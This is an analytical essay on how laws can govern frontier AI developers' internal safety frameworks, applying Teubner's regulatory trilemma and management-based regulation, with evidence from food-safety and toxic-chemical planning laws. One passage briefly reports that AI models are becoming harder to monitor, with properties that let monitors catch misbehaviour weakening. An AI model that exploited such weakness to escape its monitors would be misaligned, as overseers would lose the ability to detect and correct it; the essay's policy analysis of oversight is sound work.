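# Legislating the internal safety processes of frontier AI developers

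## Safety frameworks and the three ways regulation can fail

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each law defines the category differently, usually by the amount of computing used in training and sometimes also by revenue. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for responding to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

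Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. In 2025, the European Union issued a code of practice that companies can sign to show they meet their duties under its AI Act, and California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

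Legislators are trying to govern how engineers and managers inside a company decide that a model is too dangerous to train or release. It is unclear whether law can do this well. Lawmakers faced the same difficulty with factories and banks decades ago.

### How a framework works

A hypothetical company, Larch, has a framework that sets a capability threshold. If a model would let someone with an ordinary biology degree plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, and that person could not do so with a search engine, Larch will not release the model without extra protection.

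That is a claim about the world that nobody can measure directly, so the framework also includes a test. Sixty volunteers with biology degrees get a day to write a production plan for a harmless stand-in organism. Thirty have only a search engine, and the other thirty also have a version of the model from which engineers have removed the refusals. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The model has crossed the threshold if the volunteers who had it succeed at least twice as often as the others.

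The result is eleven successes with the model and four without it, so Larch's framework now requires safeguards before release. Engineers must add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. They must also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter. An outside team then gets two hundred hours to try to defeat the filter. If the team succeeds, Larch delays the release.

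Every step in this process depends on judgement. Someone at Larch picked a ratio of two and could have picked three. Engineers decide how hard to try to get the model to do a task before concluding that it can't. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as eleven to four, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so a manager whose product is late could call the result inconclusive without being clearly wrong. Larch can also rewrite the framework, as real developers have done. A legislator who wants Larch to be safer has to influence all these judgements from outside, through the text of a law.

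### Why a legal command changes on the way in

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner offered an account of why this is hard in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983). Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he argues that modern society has split into specialised fields such as law, business, politics and science, and that people in each field judge events by that field's own question. In law the question is whether an act was lawful, in business it is roughly whether something is profitable, and in science it is whether a finding is true. No authority stands above the fields with a question that covers them all.

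A field such as law sustains itself in a circle. Judges justify a decision by pointing to a rule, and the rule has force because judges decide by it. Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, called this autopoiesis, a term from biology that means self-production. Outside events still affect law, but they are, in the words of the 1983 essay, "selectively filtered into legal structures", and count only where a rule makes them relevant. A flood, for example, matters to a judge as a breach of a duty to maintain a dam, or as an excuse for late delivery.

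Just as lawyers understand business only through legal categories, managers understand law only through commercial ones. They see a statute as a cost, a deadline or a risk of lawsuits. Legislators tend to assume that a goal leads directly to a rule and the rule to changed behaviour, which Teubner considers a rather primitive picture of a more complex process. On this view, legislators can only prod the company from outside, and its own routines produce the response.

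Colin Scott gives an example in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*. A legislature attaches criminal penalties to breaches of a regulatory statute because it wants fewer breaches. Judges treat the statute as criminal law and apply the usual protections, including the need to prove intent and to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Those protections exist for good reasons unrelated to the regulator's aim, and they often hinder it. The courts have therefore changed the legislature's command before the company interprets it in its own way.

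Suppose a statute requires Larch to assess catastrophic risk before each release. Its lawyers ask what record would satisfy a court, its finance staff see a delay of some weeks, and its engineers, who are used to working with benchmarks, see a score to reach. Although they all act in good faith, none of them does quite what the legislator intended.

Teubner's claim that the processes inside a field are in principle beyond outside control is too strong, because governments removed lead from petrol by banning it. Presumably this worked because an inspector can measure lead with an instrument, whereas only somebody who could have run Larch's test can say whether Larch ran it properly. Teubner offered the theory of self-producing systems as a heuristic, not an established result, and a weaker reading is more believable: the more a rule depends on judgement inside the company, the more translation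 can change it.

### Irrelevance, distortion and capture

If translation always happens, it matters what it damages. The 1983 essay mentions only two bad outcomes. Law that aims at particular results is ineffective, or it works but destroys the patterns of life it enters, as Teubner thought had happened in schools and welfare services. *After legal instrumentalism?*, which Teubner (1984) issued as a working paper and reprinted in a book two years later, adds a third failure, damage to law itself. Teubner later called these three failures the regulatory trilemma. Krimpedia, an online encyclopedia of criminology, reproduces the book's definitions in its entry *Trilema regulatório*.

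Irrelevance, which Teubner calls mutual indifference, leaves both the law and the regulated field intact. The law's demand does not connect with anything people in the field already do, so their behaviour stays the same. At Larch, for example, a compliance team might write a risk assessment after managers have fixed the release date. Sociologists call this decoupling, because the formal procedure exists for display while the real work goes on separately. Outsiders easily miss this failure because compliance on paper can be perfect.

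In distortion, which Teubner calls the over-legalization of society, the law does affect the work that legislators hoped to improve, but strongly enough to harm it. Scott imagines a utilities regulator that settles most matters with companies by negotiation, with little involvement from the law. When new firms enter the market, this arrangement breaks down. Lawyers start drafting the documents, and judges resolve disputes by general principles of contract or administrative law, which may have little to do with the regulator's purpose. The equivalent at Larch would be engineers who stop writing frank memos because a plaintiff might read them, or who stop looking for dangers that nobody has named because only the named ones count towards compliance.

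Capture corresponds to what Teubner calls the over-socialization of law. Legislators or officials adopt the regulated field's way of thinking until their rules merely restate it, which damages the law but leaves the company's work intact. Teubner's definition is wider than the usual meaning of capture because it also covers law that politicians overload with their own programmes. For frontier AI, it is more useful to keep to the narrower meaning, in which the companies' interests or ways of thinking determine what the law says or how officials enforce it. If a government bent a safety law to political ends, that would still be a failure in Teubner's scheme, but the companies would not be to blame.

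Teubner (1987), in *Juridification of Social Spheres*, placed these worries in a longer history. Juridification is the spread of law into parts of life that people used to run by other means. Teubner worried less about the number of laws than about the new kind of law that the welfare state required, which exists to bring about particular results. The more exact the intended result, the further lawmakers have to intervene in work they do not understand.

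Failure is not certain, because a legal form sometimes fits a field's own routines, as contract law fits market exchange in many countries. This fit is known in the theory as structural coupling, and according to Scott it comes about in quite unpredictable ways. The theory therefore offers little guidance on which clauses to write, and Scott adds that it is extremely difficult to sell as a policy tool.

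### Reflexive law

Teubner proposed reflexive law as a way out. Contract disputes show most clearly how it differs from the alternatives. Under what Teubner calls formal law, a judge checks whether the parties really agreed, regardless of how the agreement affects them. Under substantive law, legislators and judges care about the outcome, and they set or change the terms. Reflexive law aims to even out the parties' bargaining power and make them take account of people outside the deal, but it leaves the terms to them.

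Reflexive law shapes how an organisation examines and corrects itself, without dictating the outcome. The legislator decides who must take part in a decision, by what procedure and with what powers. Teubner's main existing example was collective bargaining, where the law organises unions and employers as negotiators and leaves the wage to them. For companies, the aim was an internal control structure that could stand in for outside intervention and make managers feel the effects of their decisions on other people. The 1984 article adds an image from cybernetics, the study of control systems, in which regulator and company are black boxes to each other. Neither can see how the other turns inputs into outputs, but each can watch the pattern of exchanges between them, which becomes predictable over time.

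A law that requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework comes close to this description. The legislator leaves Larch to choose the ratio for its biology test, but Larch must explain its choice publicly and keep to it. Later scholars developed the related ideas of management-based regulation, which is a legal duty to analyse one's own risks and plan for them, and meta-regulation, which is public supervision of a company's self-regulation.

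Regulating a company's internal processes is attractive partly because officials need to know less. To set outcomes themselves, they would have to understand the whole field, and Teubner doubted that any legal system could. Keeping a company's self-examination honest takes much narrower knowledge.

However, Teubner concedes in discussing consumer protection that handing decisions to private parties "necessarily fails" where inequalities of power and information are strong enough to resist the law's attempts to even them out, as they were between consumers and manufacturers. This is awkward for frontier AI, because few fields seem to have a wider gap between what the regulated companies know and what their regulator knows.

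### Blankenburg's objection

The sharpest early critic was the sociologist Erhard Blankenburg, in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984). Teubner had presented reflexive law as a stage that legal evolution might be reaching. Blankenburg replied that Teubner had presented a preference as a trend. In his view, Teubner wanted legislators to show restraint and then found restraint emerging in history, so readers could not tell what he wished for from what he had observed.

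Blankenburg thought the historical record looked more like a cycle, with attempts at strict formal rules alternating with broader standards. Regulation by procedure was not new either. The eighteenth-century Prussian General Law left much rule-making to guilds and landowners, and by Blankenburg's account it met Teubner's criteria exactly.

The more damaging part of Blankenburg's critique was that procedural laws pile up on top of older rules and replace nothing. Union bargaining, Teubner's best example, had grown up through strikes that were often illegal, and the law came later to restrain it. When Britain tried to impose procedures on industrial relations in the early 1970s, the unions boycotted them and the government had to withdraw the act. German labour courts were meant to protect jobs, but they mostly heard people who had already lost theirs, and the cases were mostly about money.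 The courts did have an indirect effect, since larger firms wrote more detailed internal rules to stay out of them. In German schools, critics held that the bodies created to bring in outside criticism deflected it. Blankenburg ended with the suspicion that reflexive law might lead people to find new ways of avoiding law.

Teubner replied in the same issue, in the article on autopoiesis, disowning the idea of evolution that Blankenburg had attacked. Teubner writes that legal evolution has no fixed direction or built-in progress. It comes from variation, selection and retention inside law, interacting with similar processes elsewhere. Teubner also denies having promised less law, and says the trend towards more of it will probably continue, though its quality might change. In Teubner's account, procedural rules count as reflexive only if they take account of how the regulated field runs itself.

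The reply answers the charge about evolution fairly well. It is much weaker on the labour courts and the schools, which it does not discuss. Its last point also creates a risk for the theory, because a defender could now claim that any procedural law that failed was never properly reflexive. Teubner had been franker in his 1983 essay, where he called his result hypothetical and in need of strong empirical testing. So the trilemma is worth keeping as a list of things to look for, and reflexive law is worth keeping as a proposal that could fail in any of the three ways.

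### What to look for

A list of failures is useful only if a law can be found to have none of them. A determined critic will see capture in any law that companies helped write and irrelevance in any law they obey without complaint. Each failure therefore needs signs that an outsider could check and evidence that would count against it.

| Failure | Signs of it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
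| Irrelevance (mutual indifference) | Tests, safeguards and release decisions stay as they were before the law. New documents appear, but the people who decide on releases do not use them. Breaches bring no consequence. | A company delays, changes or cancels something, or keeps up a costly practice that rivals have dropped, and records or staff trace the choice to the law. |
| Distortion (over-legalization of society) | Staff move from open-ended searching to checks that are easy to document. People stop writing down doubts. Results improve on the tests the law counts and not on others. | Open-ended work and frank internal criticism hold steady or grow. Outside testers find fewer dangers that the company had missed. |
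| Capture (over-socialization of law) | Clauses follow company drafts without an independent reason. Officials adopt the companies' measures and cannot check them. Enforcement stops where it would cost the companies something. | Officials impose a duty that the companies fought, or reach a finding that contradicts a company's own, and it sticks. |

Irrelevance is the hardest failure to judge, because we have to guess what would have happened without the law. If Larch already did everything a new statute requires, its behaviour will not change when the statute takes effect. The statute may still matter two years later, when a competitor releases a stronger model and Larch's managers would like to skip the biology test. A fair test of whether the law is irrelevant therefore has to look at a time when the developer was under pressure to weaken its safety process. If there has been no such time,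 the question remains open.

Cost to a company is easy to mistake for distortion, which means that the safety work itself got worse. If Larch releases a model six weeks late because the outside team needed its two hundred hours, the law has slowed the business, and that may be exactly what legislators wanted. A company that complains of red tape because of such a delay hasn't shown that its safety work suffered.

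The failures also overlap. Companies that win a vague definition have captured the text, and the resulting law may change nothing. It then helps to ask which failure came first, because a better-drafted clause will not fix a law whose drafting the companies control.

### How companies come to shape the rules

Capture happens by several routes, and they leave different traces.

Lobbying mostly affects the text of a law. Companies pay people to persuade legislators, and the effects show up in public records of spending and in successive drafts, where definitions narrow from one version to the next. Lobbying by itself is not capture, since Larch might truthfully tell a committee that a proposed test would not detect the danger it is meant to detect. A clause is suspicious when it serves the companies and nobody can give a safety reason for it.

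Staff movement between developers and regulators mostly affects enforcement. An official who came from a developer, or hopes to work for one, may go easy on it without being told to. Career records make these ties fairly easy to see but hard to interpret, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers. An agency that refused to hire them might be independent but lack expertise. Where there is enough data, a better check is whether officials with such ties decide differently from colleagues without them.

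Regulators can come to depend on the companies' expertise without any lobbying or job offers. Scott counts information, along with wealth and organisational capacity, among the sources of power that private bodies hold against regulators. To rerun the biology test in Larch's report, an honest official would need the model with its refusals removed, sixty volunteers and a panel of experts. Without these, she would have only Larch's report to go on. After a few such reports, she would come to think of a dangerous model as one that doubles a novice's success rate, because she would never have worked with another definition.

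This route is the closest to what Teubner meant by over-socialization, and it challenges the most appealing claim of reflexive law, that officials can regulate with less knowledge. An official who cannot tell a good test from a bad one can confirm only that a test took place and that somebody signed the form. The usual remedies for capture do not solve this problem. Disclosure rules expose lobbying, and waiting periods between jobs slow the movement of staff, but a regulator that depends on the companies for its understanding needs its own testers with access to the models, or third-party verification, in which an outside body checks a company's safety claims.

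## Ordering specific conduct or regulating a company's own management

A legislature worried about Larch's model and dangerous pathogens could pass any of four laws, each of which would demand something different of the company and of the officials or judges who had to apply it.

### Four laws for one danger

A law could require every developer to put a filter of a set design in front of its model to block questions on a list of biology topics. An inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the filter was there. Writing the rule is harder, because its drafters have to know that the filter works and will still work on next year's model. If users learn to split a forbidden question into ten harmless-looking ones, a developer can comply fully while its model remains dangerous.

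Another law could limit a measured result. Larch could choose its own safeguards, provided that novices with the released model succeed no more than one and a half times as often as novices with a search engine. Officials would need a test that tracks the real danger, and they would have to run it themselves or be able to tell when Larch had run it badly, but they would not need to understand filters. Both laws are command-and-control regulation, which orders specific conduct or results and punishes departures from them.

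Alternatively, the law could oblige Larch to work out how its models might help someone make a pathogen, write down what it will do about that, and then do it. This is management-based regulation, and a legal duty to write and follow a safety framework is an example. An official needs to be able to recognise a serious analysis and find out whether Larch's staff did what the plan required, but she does not need to know the right filter or the right test.

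Finally, the legislature could order nothing in advance and make Larch pay damages if its model contributes to an outbreak. Officials would need to know almost nothing beforehand, but a court would later have to establish that the attacker used Larch's model, that a textbook would not have served as well, and usually that a careful developer would have acted differently. Larch also has to be able to pay. Because a company can lose only what it owns, the threat of damages gives managers little reason to guard against a harm many times larger than the company.

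In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) mention liability only in passing, saying that it is sometimes too weak by itself, especially against pollution. They focus on how to choose among the other three approaches.

### When a duty to plan makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer first distinguish types of regulation by the stage at which they apply. A company plans, then acts, and its actions affect the public. Management-based regulation applies to the planning, a rule about safeguards applies to the action, and a limit on results applies at the end. If officials could learn everything without effort, any of the three would work. Since they can't, the choice depends on what they can easily find out.

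If officials can measure the results that matter, or a close proxy, they should set limits on them and let each company find the cheapest way to comply. If companies are alike and their technology stays the same for years, officials can identify one good safeguard and require it of everybody. Neither approach works well when results are hard to measure and companies differ widely or change quickly. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for making companies plan in those conditions. They assume that a company can generally work out how to reach a public goal more easily than a government can.

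Food safety is one example of regulating a company's own management. An inspector who pokes and sniffs a carcass cannot detect bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Processors also differ, and no two juice makers use the same fruit, technique and building. In the 1990s American regulators therefore required meat, poultry and fish processors to adopt a system called HACCP, for hazard analysis and critical control points. Each company identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, and records what it did when something went over the limit.

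A company that knows more than its regulator may still not want to use that knowledge, and Coglianese and Lazer model its incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without penalties, the company plans if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and it carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. The law can add a penalty *P*₁ for not planning and a penalty *P*₂ for planning but not following through. The company will then carry out a plan that loses money if the loss is smaller than *P*₂.

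Enforcing whatever plans companies write may not be enough, because it can discourage them from studying their own processes. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its process will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, which will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the law will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value then falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not doing it.

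A law that makes developers follow their safety frameworks, but doesn't govern what goes into them, gives developers a reason to write frameworks that commit them to little. At Larch, an engineer's proposal to test the model for a new kind of danger could create a new obligation, and a manager who considered only the cost would refuse it.

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the one in which neither the planning nor the follow-through pays for itself. The law must then require both, and officials must be able to check both. Companies will write plans that are cheap to carry out if officials cannot judge the planning, and will ignore good plans if officials cannot see whether they are followed. Officials therefore need access to the company's data, the skill to tell whether the plan fits the data, and some way of observing the staff at work. A company's expertise is most valuable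 for finding hidden hazards, which are also the easiest for it to conceal from officials.

Legislators must also decide how precise to make the duty. If a statute requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors cannot enforce it consistently, and some will interpret it in the company's favour. If it lists every step, companies lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Some agencies write a short binding duty and put the detail in formally optional guidance, though companies may come to treat the guidance as binding.

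HACCP's early results were mixed. The agency responsible for fish visited each processor once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still broke the rules. Meat and poultry plants had inspectors on site continuously, but they could check only whether workers followed the plan, not whether the plan itself was sound. When the agriculture department reviewed 47 of the plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and the hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of those.

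Yet *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. The department had also set limits on *Salmonella* itself, so the declines cannot be attributed to planning alone.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

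Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. The most important outcome is avoiding a catastrophe, and a few years without one are little evidence of how likely it was. Regulators have to rely on substitutes, mainly tests of what models can do, and these tests are becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

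Part of the reason is cost. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, which means paying people to do the tasks. The best public models now complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost over a million dollars.

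More money does not solve the problem of measuring performance on tasks that need judgement, such as choosing a research direction, because no program can check the answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also getting harder to monitor as they work. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

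The condition about differences between companies is less clearly met. Coglianese and Lazer were thinking of populations like the 25,000 or more facilities under the American rule on chemical accidents. Frontier developers are few, and at any one time they do much the same thing, training large neural networks on vast amounts of data and then refining their behaviour, so a single rule could plausibly cover them all. However, the condition also covers change over time, and frontier AI easily meets that part, because a filter that was adequate for one model may be useless for its successor a few months later.

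So the case for management-based regulation of frontier AI depends mostly on speed and poor measurement, and only a little on variety among companies, which affects how to design the law. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator overseeing many sites cannot practically approve every plan in advance. With only a handful of frontier developers, the number of plans is no obstacle, but the regulator would lack people who can judge them.

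Larch certainly knows more about its model than any official does, but it may still not know enough to judge it reliably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusual access, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. A meat processor can test for bacteria with methods that microbiologists have already established, whereas an AI developer has to invent the method and then judge its own model by it.

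The same assessment shows how little the public may learn. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An official with legal powers might see the full record, but outsiders would not have it to check the official's judgement.

### Supervising self-regulation

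Under a duty to plan, the government directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a government in this role a meta-regulator. The legal scholar Christine Parker had earlier developed the idea of meta-regulation in her book *The Open Corporation* (2002). In her version, a company must have a compliance system and ask whether that system serves the law's purpose, and officials learn from the answers and adjust their own demands.

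This leaves open who decides the purpose. Parker (2008), in *The Pluralization of Regulation*, distinguishes two answers. In responsive law, an idea of the sociologist Philip Selznick, politics settles the broad values and companies work out the details. In Teubner's reflexive law, the people concerned choose the values as well. Parker argues that both are necessary, since either alone is impractical or dangerous.

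A purely reflexive statute would let Larch conclude, after proper consultation, that a better research tool justifies some help with pathogens. A responsive statute would set the aim of preventing mass-casualty weapons and let Larch choose the test.

Responsive law also includes a theory of enforcement, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's pyramid. Officials start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate. At the top is an order that stops the company from operating. Persuasion works partly because managers know officials can go that far, so it is weaker when a regulator can only write letters.

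Parker also points out that a company's safety programme competes with its other management systems and that different parts of the business understand it differently, much as Larch's lawyers, finance staff and engineers read the same statute differently. A regulator who meets only the compliance office would miss both the competition and the differences in understanding.

### Leashes or guardrails

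Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare fixed rules for AI to a guardrail, which stays in one place and works without anyone's attention. Such rules require officials to know in advance which path is safe, but the technology takes too many paths and keeps changing them. Fixed rules can also make people think they can relax once the rules are in place. The paper's alternative is a leash, which allows movement but protects passers-by only while somebody holds it.

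The "leash" that Coglianese and Crum propose is a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. A developer would document what its system is for and how it could fail, try to break it during training, monitor it after release, and open its records to officials or auditors. Developers with more dangerous systems or bad records would face stricter duties, up to needing official approval of their plans. Coglianese and Crum leave room for some fixed rules where a risk is well understood. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

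Their case is strong for AI as a whole, which includes film recommendations, braking systems and cancer screening, but it applies less well to catastrophic risks from a few frontier models. The harms they describe, such as a fatal collision with a self-driving car or social media posts that may have contributed to a suicide, are terrible but limited, and companies and officials can learn from each one. A company may get no such warning before its model helps somebody start an epidemic. For such dangers, a few crude prohibitions could be justified, even though they would reduce flexibility and sometimes stop harmless work.

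### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat this choice as a question of timing. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, whereas a rule would specify the test protocol developers must follow. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce. They recommend that legislators start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build the state's own expertise. In their view, the regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

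The proposal explicitly assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them but lack the incentive to serve the public. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access, yet can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. Those last two assumptions are hard to reconcile. Judging a plan is probably easier than designing one, but the meat inspectors could not do even the easier task. Without capable supervisors, principles would leave developers to interpret their own duties, so building expertise cannot be left until after the other recommendations are carried out.

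Coglianese and Crum think AI will always need a "leash", meaning regulation of a company's own management, because AI is inherently varied and changing, whereas Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of good rules largely to immaturity, which experience can cure. Who is right depends on whether safety practices stabilise faster than models change. In the meantime, legislators can follow both views by mandating the few practices that have stabilised and requiring companies to produce plans for the rest.

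Britain is trying a softer version of the sequence, in which companies help write the practices before any law makes them binding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it does not wish to mandate requirements. This approach is sensible if the companies have the knowledge, but it can also turn an industry's habits into the legal standard.

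### Compliance for show

Critics of management-based regulation have studied companies that already had elaborate internal controls. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that American law, in fields from employment to the environment, lowers a company's liability if it can show that it has an internal compliance system, although there is little evidence that such systems reduce misconduct. This gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest system a court will accept. If this argument also holds for AI, a law on frameworks will produce more documents and compliance staff without changing tests or release decisions, and developers with the most impressive frameworks will break their commitments about as often as the rest.

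Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that organisations shape the laws meant to regulate them. American statutes banned discrimination at work without defining it closely, so employers and their personnel departments devised policies and complaint procedures to show good faith. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. If Edelman's theory holds for frontier AI, official standards will come to resemble what developers already do, and regulators and courts will accept a framework because it has the usual chapters. If a regulator or court found a complete and conventional framework inadequate, that would count against the theory.

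Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing is often a ritual that produces reassurance. Auditors tend to check an organisation's control system instead of the work it is supposed to control, and the organisation reshapes its work to make it easy to audit. When an audit misses a disaster, the usual response is more auditing. At Larch, Power would expect the auditor to check the paperwork for the biology test without asking whether sixty volunteers can reveal anything useful. An auditor who repeated the test, got a different answer and delayed a release would be evidence against his argument.

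Defenders concede much of this. Coglianese and Crum accept that without continuing oversight companies may "go through the motions", and Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to skimp on analysis wherever they can. They reply that the critics have described badly supervised self-regulation, and that the remedy is inspectors who check more than the paperwork. They add that a duty to plan should be judged against the available alternatives. Command-and-control rules may fail just as badly where nobody can measure the result or specify the right safeguard, so they argue that imperfect results are not a strong objection to a duty to plan.

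The evidence from the food plants supports both sides. The incomplete hazard analyses in 42 of 47 plants are what Krawiec would have predicted. But government reviewers found them and called them violations, which is hard to reconcile with Edelman's account of officials who defer to whatever companies have written. The reviewers found them through in-depth reviews of fewer than 1% of the plants, where inspectors had already been present every day.

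The defenders' best evidence is that *Salmonella* fell even though many plans were poor, which suggests that a poor plan can still improve what workers do. Frontier AI has no equivalent of a *Salmonella* count, so a defender of framework laws has to point to decisions that a company made differently because of those laws.

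## American laws that made factories plan to cut toxic chemicals

Since the late 1980s, American manufacturers have had to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals, in pounds, to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database. When some states began to require factories to write plans for using fewer of these chemicals, researchers could compare releases with and without a planning law. This makes the state laws a better test of compulsory planning than the meat and poultry rules, which combined planning with limits on *Salmonella*.

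The best-known of these laws is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on contamination. By the late 1980s, a campaign group called MassPIRG looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid the bans, and the legislature passed the resulting compromise unanimously.

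### What the Act requires

The Act covers manufacturers and some other businesses, such as utilities, if they have at least ten full-time employees and use more than a threshold weight of a listed chemical. The state's environment department, MassDEP, counted 430 such facilities in its *Reporting Year 2023 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2025). Together, they used 128 of the more than 1,500 listed substances.

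Each facility reports every year how much of each chemical it used, shipped in its products, generated as waste, released on site and sent elsewhere for treatment. The Act aimed to make factories need less of these chemicals. A filter on a chimney cuts releases, but the factory still needs as much of the chemical as before.

The facility must also write a plan and normally update it every two years. The Massachusetts General Court, the state legislature, set out the plan's contents in *Section 11*. For each production unit, managers must analyse current and projected use of toxic chemicals, evaluate alternative technologies and procedures, and list the changes they will make, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings. Six months before the plan is due, they must tell all employees about it and ask for suggestions.

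A state-certified planner must then confirm that the plan meets the official criteria. Under MassDEP's guidance, the planner can be an employee of the company or a consultant it hires. The plan stays at the factory, but the state receives a summary, and MassDEP audits several plans a year. Companies also pay an annual fee, which helps fund the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and a state office that gives free, confidential technical advice.

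MassDEP can fine a company that fails to report, plan or pay, but not one that ignores its own plan. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the Act sets a penalty for not planning, *P*₁, but the penalty for not following through, *P*₂, is zero.

### Why a plan might change anything

The usual argument is that planning saves a factory more money than it costs. A factory pays to buy a solvent and often pays again to dispose of the waste, so using less can save money on both. Yet managers had to be forced to look for these savings. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* attributes this to the time and money that looking takes, which the likely gain may be too small to justify.

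Suppose a study of a metal-plating line costs $20,000 and has a one-in-four chance of finding a change that would save $60,000. The expected saving is $15,000, which is less than the study costs, so a sensible manager doesn't commission it. If a law makes a hundred such shops do the study, they spend $2 million, and on average 25 of them find the change and save $1.5 million between them. Those 25 will make the change without any threat of a fine, because they have already paid for the study and the change saves them money. The town is cleaner as a result, but the industry as a whole loses $500,000.

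So planning can lead to voluntary action without paying for itself. It pays for itself only if the savings exceed the cost of all the plans, including those where companies found nothing useful. Success stories from individual companies can't show whether that happens. TURI (2026) credits toxics reduction with cost savings and business growth, but in *Enhancing Competitiveness through Toxics Use Reduction* (2026) it warns that the report's figures may not capture all the costs and savings of the projects it examined.

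Planning may also work by drawing managers' attention to chemicals they had taken for granted. The evidence comes from a survey of 561 facilities, which Massey (2011) reported for TURI in *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*. The benefits mentioned most often by the 196 that replied were more management attention to environmental practices, better worker health and safety, and financial savings. However, TURI helps run the programme, and companies that found planning useless may have been less likely to reply.

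Finally, the annual reports let neighbours and campaigners see what a factory uses and put pressure on its managers. This works only for figures that are public, and in 2023 eight facilities claimed trade secrecy for a combined 167 million pounds of chemical use, about 30% of the state's total.

### Bennear's comparison of states

The most important study of these laws, Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States. It compared plants subject to the toxic chemical planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s with plants that were not. Plants subject to the laws cut their total releases by more and were more likely to take up source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less pollution. Coglianese and Nash give an early estimate from the same research that regulated facilities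 reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable unregulated ones.

A simple before-and-after comparison would not have been enough, since releases were falling for other reasons too. The remedy is to subtract the change among plants that had no planning law:

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without it)

In a hypothetical example, plants in one state average 200,000 pounds of releases before a law takes effect in 1991 and 130,000 three years later. Over the same period, average releases fall from 200,000 to 170,000 pounds at plants in a state that adopts its own law in 1995. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of 40,000 pounds, the difference between the 70,000-pound drop in the first state and the 30,000-pound drop in the second. When the second state adopts its law, researchers can check whether its releases start to fall faster too.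 Different adoption dates make the estimate more reliable because a local recession that coincides with one law is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had a law. That assumption may not hold for Massachusetts, where public anger like that after Woburn could have pushed factories to cut releases even without a law.

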